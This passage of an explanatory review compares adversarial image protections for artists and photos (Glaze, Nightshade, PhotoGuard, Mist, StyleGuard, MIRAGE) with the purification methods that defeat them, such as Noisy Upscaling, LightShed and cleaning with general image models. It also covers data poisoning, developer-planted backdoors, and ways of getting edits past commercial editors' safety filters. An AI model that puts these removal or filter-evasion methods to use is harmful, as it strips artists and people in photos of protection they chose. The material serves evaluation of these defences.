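To support using Nightshade as a deterrent, Shan and colleagues argue that large companies have promised to respect robots.txt but small ones have no incentive to, and that nobody can reliably detect violations. They also say a poisoned model would be hard to repair, because methods for removing the influence of particular images don't work at this scale and the developer would have to return to an earlier version. Even a developer who could detect the poisoned images would have to leave them out of training, as the artist wanted.

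One objection is that developers will adapt. Werdmuller calls Nightshade part of an "unwinnable arms race" in which each tool leads to a countermeasure and then to another tool. The countermeasures the Nightshade team tried were weak. Discarding images that seemed not to match their captions caught 47 percent of the poisoned ones but lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4 percent. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one lowered it by less than 6 percent. The team conceded that a matching model built for the purpose might do better, and captioning software has improved a great deal since 2023. Developers who learn to remove the perturbation would also not need to discard the images.

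Nightshade can also harm developers who respect opt-outs. If a poisoned picture is posted without an opt-out, or copied to a site that has none, it can end up in the training data of a developer who follows every rule. For the deterrent to work as its makers intend, artists need to use Nightshade together with opt-outs, and the opt-outs need to still apply when the pictures are copied.

Shan and colleagues show experimentally that poisoning can damage a model, but they don't test whether the threat changes what developers do. They hope the threat will encourage developers to license their training data. Werdmuller likewise thinks real agreements will be necessary in the end.

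### Protection supplied by the developer

Under the plan proposed with PhotoGuard, a company that releases an image generator would also offer a service that lets people and photo-sharing platforms immunize pictures against it by adding perturbations. When the company trained its next model, it would use those perturbations as backdoors, teaching the model to produce bad edits whenever it encountered them, so that photos immunized years earlier would stay protected.

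Here the model's developer plants the backdoor, whereas normally someone working against the developer would. Salman and colleagues argue that this would keep old perturbations effective. They also suggest that governments could compel developers to take part, so the plan would not depend entirely on goodwill.

An opt-out affects only what a model is trained on, so it does not stop someone from giving the finished model a stranger's photo and asking for a fake. PhotoGuard's planned backdoor should make that edit fail, regardless of the user's intent. The plan is weakest for generators whose developers refuse to join and for openly available models, whose users could probably remove the backdoor with further training.

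## What did tests of several tools together find?

Most outside tests of these tools involve purification. The tester processes a protected picture so that it still looks right but no longer misleads the model, then edits it or trains on it as usual. The first tests, in 2023, covered only one or two tools each.

In *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023), Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein saved PhotoGuard's protected photos as compressed JPEG files before editing them. Moderate compression let the edits work again on photos protected by either version of PhotoGuard. Rotating or flipping the photos did not defeat the protection. The evidence is a few example pictures, but JPEG is so common that someone could remove the protection by accident, for instance by taking a screenshot. The researchers also criticised the Glaze team for testing only very heavy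 compression, which can ruin the imitations even without Glaze.

Later in 2023, *IMPRESS*, by Cao, Li and colleagues, tested both PhotoGuard and Glaze. They noticed that an ordinary picture is almost unchanged after a latent diffusion model compresses and rebuilds it, while a protected picture comes out visibly different. IMPRESS searches for a picture that looks like the protected one but comes through this process intact. Plain JPEG compression did about as well as IMPRESS against PhotoGuard, but much worse against Glaze. The artist's genre was among CLIP's top three guesses for 90.8 percent of imitations from models trained on clean art, 42.5 percent when the art was protected with Glaze, and 87 percent when IMPRESS was then applied to the protected art.

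However, Cao and colleagues had to write their own version of Glaze from the published description. The Glaze team had reported about 4 percent on a very similar measure, so this version may have been much weaker than the original. The choice of artists may also explain part of the gap, since *IMPRESS* focused on famous painters such as Monet, whose styles the base model could already reproduce.

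The Glaze team raised this second point in its reply, *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The team ran the IMPRESS code on work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, and got imitations full of visible flaws. It also found that IMPRESS blurred clean pictures. The evidence was again a handful of examples, but the team's criticism of the measurements is more persuasive. CLIP still classifies a very bad cubist picture as cubism, so a measure based on it can count a useless imitation as a success. The team had used the same measure in the Glaze paper but dropped it in October 2023.

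### Ten artists and three tools

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, relied on human raters instead. They tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, with 18 images each. Every image carried the protection, which is the best case for the tools. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected images, first as they were and then after each of four purification methods:

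- Adding random noise.
- DiffPure, in which a second image generator adds some noise to the picture and then removes it, ideally along with the perturbation.
- Noisy Upscaling, which adds noise and then uses a model that enlarges pictures to clean it up.
- IMPRESS++, an extended version of IMPRESS that needs access to the inside of the image generator.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of them presumably not artists, then compared pairs of generated images. One image came from a model trained on protected art, the other from a model trained on the same art without protection. The raters chose the image with the higher quality and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. With ten prompts and five raters per pair, there were 50 votes per artist on each question. The score is the percentage of votes that went to the model trained on protected art. A score of 50 percent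 means the protection had no visible effect, and a score near zero means it worked very well.

The table gives the average scores in percent, first for quality and then for style.

| Tool | No removal | Added noise | DiffPure | IMPRESS++ | Noisy Upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 22 / 31 | 30 / 35 | 32 / 38 | 35 / 28 | 39 / 42 |
| Mist | 9 / 19 | 21 / 35 | 36 / 37 | 37 / 32 | 43 / 44 |
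| Anti-DreamBooth | 12 / 22 | 21 / 31 | 27 / 31 | 32 / 29 | 45 / 44 |

Noisy Upscaling worked best. With quality and style averaged, the median artist's score was above 40 percent for every tool. Noisy Upscaling worked about equally well on contemporary artists (43.5 percent) and historical ones (42.2 percent), so the Glaze team's main objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply to it.

Careless raters would push every score towards 50 percent and make the tools look worse than they are. To limit this, Hönig and colleagues accepted answers only from raters who got at least 80 percent of the control questions right. The low scores in the "no removal" column also show that raters could see the damage when it was there. The "best of four" scores, between 51 and 62 percent, are less informative because the raters' own votes decided which method was best for each picture. The highest of four vote counts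 will often be above 50 percent by luck.

Glaze had the weakest results before anyone tried to remove the protections. Hönig and colleagues put its score at 30 percent, which fits the style result better than the quality result. They contrast this with a maximum of 10 percent that they derived from the Glaze team's original study, but that study asked a different question, with artists rating imitations one set at a time. The gap more likely comes from the training setup. The fine-tuning program the Glaze team shared used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper had stated version 2.1, and it produced poorer imitations even from unprotected art. Glaze held up well with that program but much less well with a standard one, and artists can't choose which one a mimic will use.

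The study covered only ten artists, and results varied a lot between them. After Noisy Upscaling, Glaze's quality score was 12 percent for one contemporary artist and 56 percent for Alphonse Mucha. The model imitated the contemporary artist poorly even from unprotected work. The team would have preferred artists as raters, but most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study that might expose the tools' weaknesses. The team used one base model and did not test PhotoGuard or Nightshade.

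The test also put Mist at a disadvantage. Hönig and colleagues used only the part of Mist that targets the encoder, because they couldn't get the other part to protect reliably. They also set the budget at 8/255, less than half the 17/255 in the Mist paper. They later tried Mist's second version and Glaze 2.0 on one artist's cartoon-like work. Judging by the sample pictures, Noisy Upscaling still gave close imitations.

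### The dispute with the Glaze team

Hönig and colleagues informed the tools' makers before publishing. In a note on the Glaze website, the Glaze team confirmed that Noisy Upscaling had a "significant impact" on version 1 and "some impact" on version 2.0. But it said removing the protection often damages the picture, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work, because the upscaler replaces the artist's details with guesses.

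The Glaze team first tested this with its own version of the attack, and later said the researchers' code gave better images. Hönig and colleagues had also checked for damage directly by applying Noisy Upscaling to unprotected originals by six of the artists. Raters preferred the processed picture 50 percent of the time for quality and 48.3 percent for style. The check covered only two works per artist, and a professional might notice more, but serious damage to most art seems unlikely. Which styles are best protected depends on the attack. The Glaze team found smooth styles harder to recover with IMPRESS but more vulnerable to Noisy Upscaling.

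The team responded with Glaze 2.1. Hönig and colleagues write that this version protects against the specific attacks they describe. In its note, the Glaze team claims only that protection is stronger than before and that the effects vary between styles and artists. Neither source gives rater scores for version 2.1, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

The larger disagreement is about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues urge the development of alternatives and warn that artists who trust a weak tool may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. According to the Glaze note, their paper's key message is that nobody should release tools that might later break and that imperfect protection is worse than none, but the paper doesn't go that far. A weak tool harms artists who post work only because they trust it. Artists who know its limits and would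 have posted anyway lose much less, mainly some image quality and the time the tool takes to run.

Hönig and colleagues' criticism that the tools give a "false sense of security" is partly fair in Glaze's case. A page on the University of Chicago website says that Glaze is "not a permanent solution", but also that screenshots, compression and added noise don't break it because it is "not brittle". In the ten-artist test, noise alone had only a limited effect on the protection, but noise followed by upscaling removed most of the remaining protection.

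The Glaze team compares its tool to antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. It expects artists to install updates and treat their pictures again. This works for new pictures, but the comparison fails for those already online, because a new version of Glaze doesn't protect copies that someone has downloaded or that remain in a web archive. A mimic with enough of those copies may never need the newer pictures.

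This first-mover disadvantage arises because the artist commits to a perturbation before the mimic picks a removal method. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made the same argument about PhotoGuard. They added that people can still see what a protected picture shows, which proves that the information is there to recover. Improving the perturbation can't change that as long as the picture has to look right to people.

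The "no removal" column is the best evidence for the Glaze team's position. People who train on protected pictures without cleaning them get noticeably worse imitations, and some will give up at that point, though nobody knows how many. The team has also suggested that removing Glaze might break a US law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, but it presents this as an open legal question.

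### Newer protections and easier removal

Some researchers have since designed perturbations to withstand purification. In *StyleGuard*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) included stand-in purifiers and upscalers when calculating the perturbation, so that it would disrupt them too. They compared their tool with five others on work by 40 artists, measuring precision against imitations from a model trained on clean art. Unprotected art scored 0.60. Before any attempt to remove the perturbations, Glaze lowered the score to 0.15, Anti-DreamBooth to 0.05 and Mist to zero. After Noisy Upscaling, Glaze scored 0.60, Anti-DreamBooth 0.50 and Mist 0.45, while StyleGuard stayed at zero.

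These results support Hönig and colleagues' main finding with more artists and a different measure. They are weaker evidence that StyleGuard works, since Glaze and Mist also looked very strong in their makers' first tests. Li and colleagues sensibly tested StyleGuard on an upscaler they had not used to compute the perturbation, but they concede that it is less effective against commercial upscalers and against LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. StyleGuard also takes about 20 minutes per image.

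*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (November 2026) introduces PDM, a method whose main advance is speed. PDM trains a generator once, which can then protect each new picture in a single pass. In its makers' comparison with nine other methods, PDM gave the strongest protection on every measure for both faces and art.

Removal has also become easier. LightShed was presented in 2025 as a way to detect and remove protections including Glaze and Nightshade. It relies on the fact that anyone can run the tools. An attacker makes many pairs of protected and unprotected pictures, trains a model on them to predict the perturbation, and can then subtract it, all without the tools' source code. Detection alone would be enough to stop Nightshade's poisoning.

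In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (February 2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues argue that attackers no longer need specialised methods. In eight case studies, they simply prompted general image models to clean up the protected pictures. Mist was the only tool compared here that they tested. In one test, they trained a model on 19 protected Van Gogh paintings. CLIP ranked his style among its top three matches for 1.3 percent of the imitations when the protection was left in place, and for 74.6 percent after cleaning with FLUX, an openly available image model. An earlier specialised method reached 48.2 percent. This is a large effect, but the base model already knew Van Gogh's style, and the comparison lacks a figure for unprotected paintings.

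The second test of Mist used photos of cats, textual inversion and human raters. The raters clearly preferred images made after cleaning the photos with OpenAI's GPT-4o to those made after cleaning with LightShed or Noisy Upscaling. But they showed no significant preference for images made from unprotected photos over those made from Mist-protected photos that hadn't been cleaned. There may have been little protection to remove, so the test is better evidence of which method produces attractive pictures than of which one defeats Mist.

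### Commercial editors

*MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested PhotoGuard and several related methods in June 2026 on commercial photo-editing services from OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models outsiders cannot inspect. PhotoGuard's perturbations, computed against a recent open model, rarely stopped the commercial editors.

MIRAGE, the team's own method, targets the safety filter that checks an uploaded picture. It alters the picture to resemble forbidden content, such as sexual images, to several open models, in the hope that the company's filter will also flag it and refuse the edit. With changes limited to 16/255, it blocked more than 88 percent of edits on each service. Compression and resizing made almost no difference, and the lowest block rate after simple processing was 72 percent, for a social-media-style crop.

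Determined attackers got more edits past the filters. After they cleaned the picture with an open image model, OpenAI's service refused only about 56 percent of requests. A direct attempt to reverse the perturbation cut refusals to 12.5 percent at Google and xAI, though an AI judge found that the person in the edited picture no longer looked the same. Someone who edits with an open model on their own computer avoids the filter. The companies can also change their filters at any time, which could weaken MIRAGE's protection for photos already online.

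### Why the tests don't produce a ranking

Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, came closest to a common test of these tools. They compared eight methods, including PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM and both versions of Anti-DreamBooth, on 50 sets of faces and 50 sets of paintings. They used the same pixel budgets and the same DreamBooth training for every method. They found that no method was best overall, and they did not test purification.

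Their results also depend heavily on the measure. On paintings, PhotoGuard raised FID from 321 to 406, more than either version of Anti-DreamBooth, which suggests strong protection. But on LIQE, an automatic score for image quality, imitations of art protected with PhotoGuard scored slightly better than imitations of unprotected art (2.10 against 2.07), while those of art protected with Anti-DreamBooth scored far worse (1.07 for both versions). None of the measures directly tests whether an imitation has the artist's style or a portrait shows the right person. Human raters can judge that, but they are expensive, and ordinary raters may miss things that an artist would see.

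Ye and colleagues left Glaze out of this comparison, probably because they built the comparison from open-source code. Hönig and colleagues ran the public Glaze app at its highest setting because the Glaze team declined their request for a version with adjustable settings. They could not match its perturbation budget to the other tools' because Glaze limits its changes with LPIPS. They judged by eye that Glaze changed the pictures no more than Mist and Anti-DreamBooth did. Glaze's weaker scores before removal may therefore partly reflect a gentler perturbation, which many artists would prefer.
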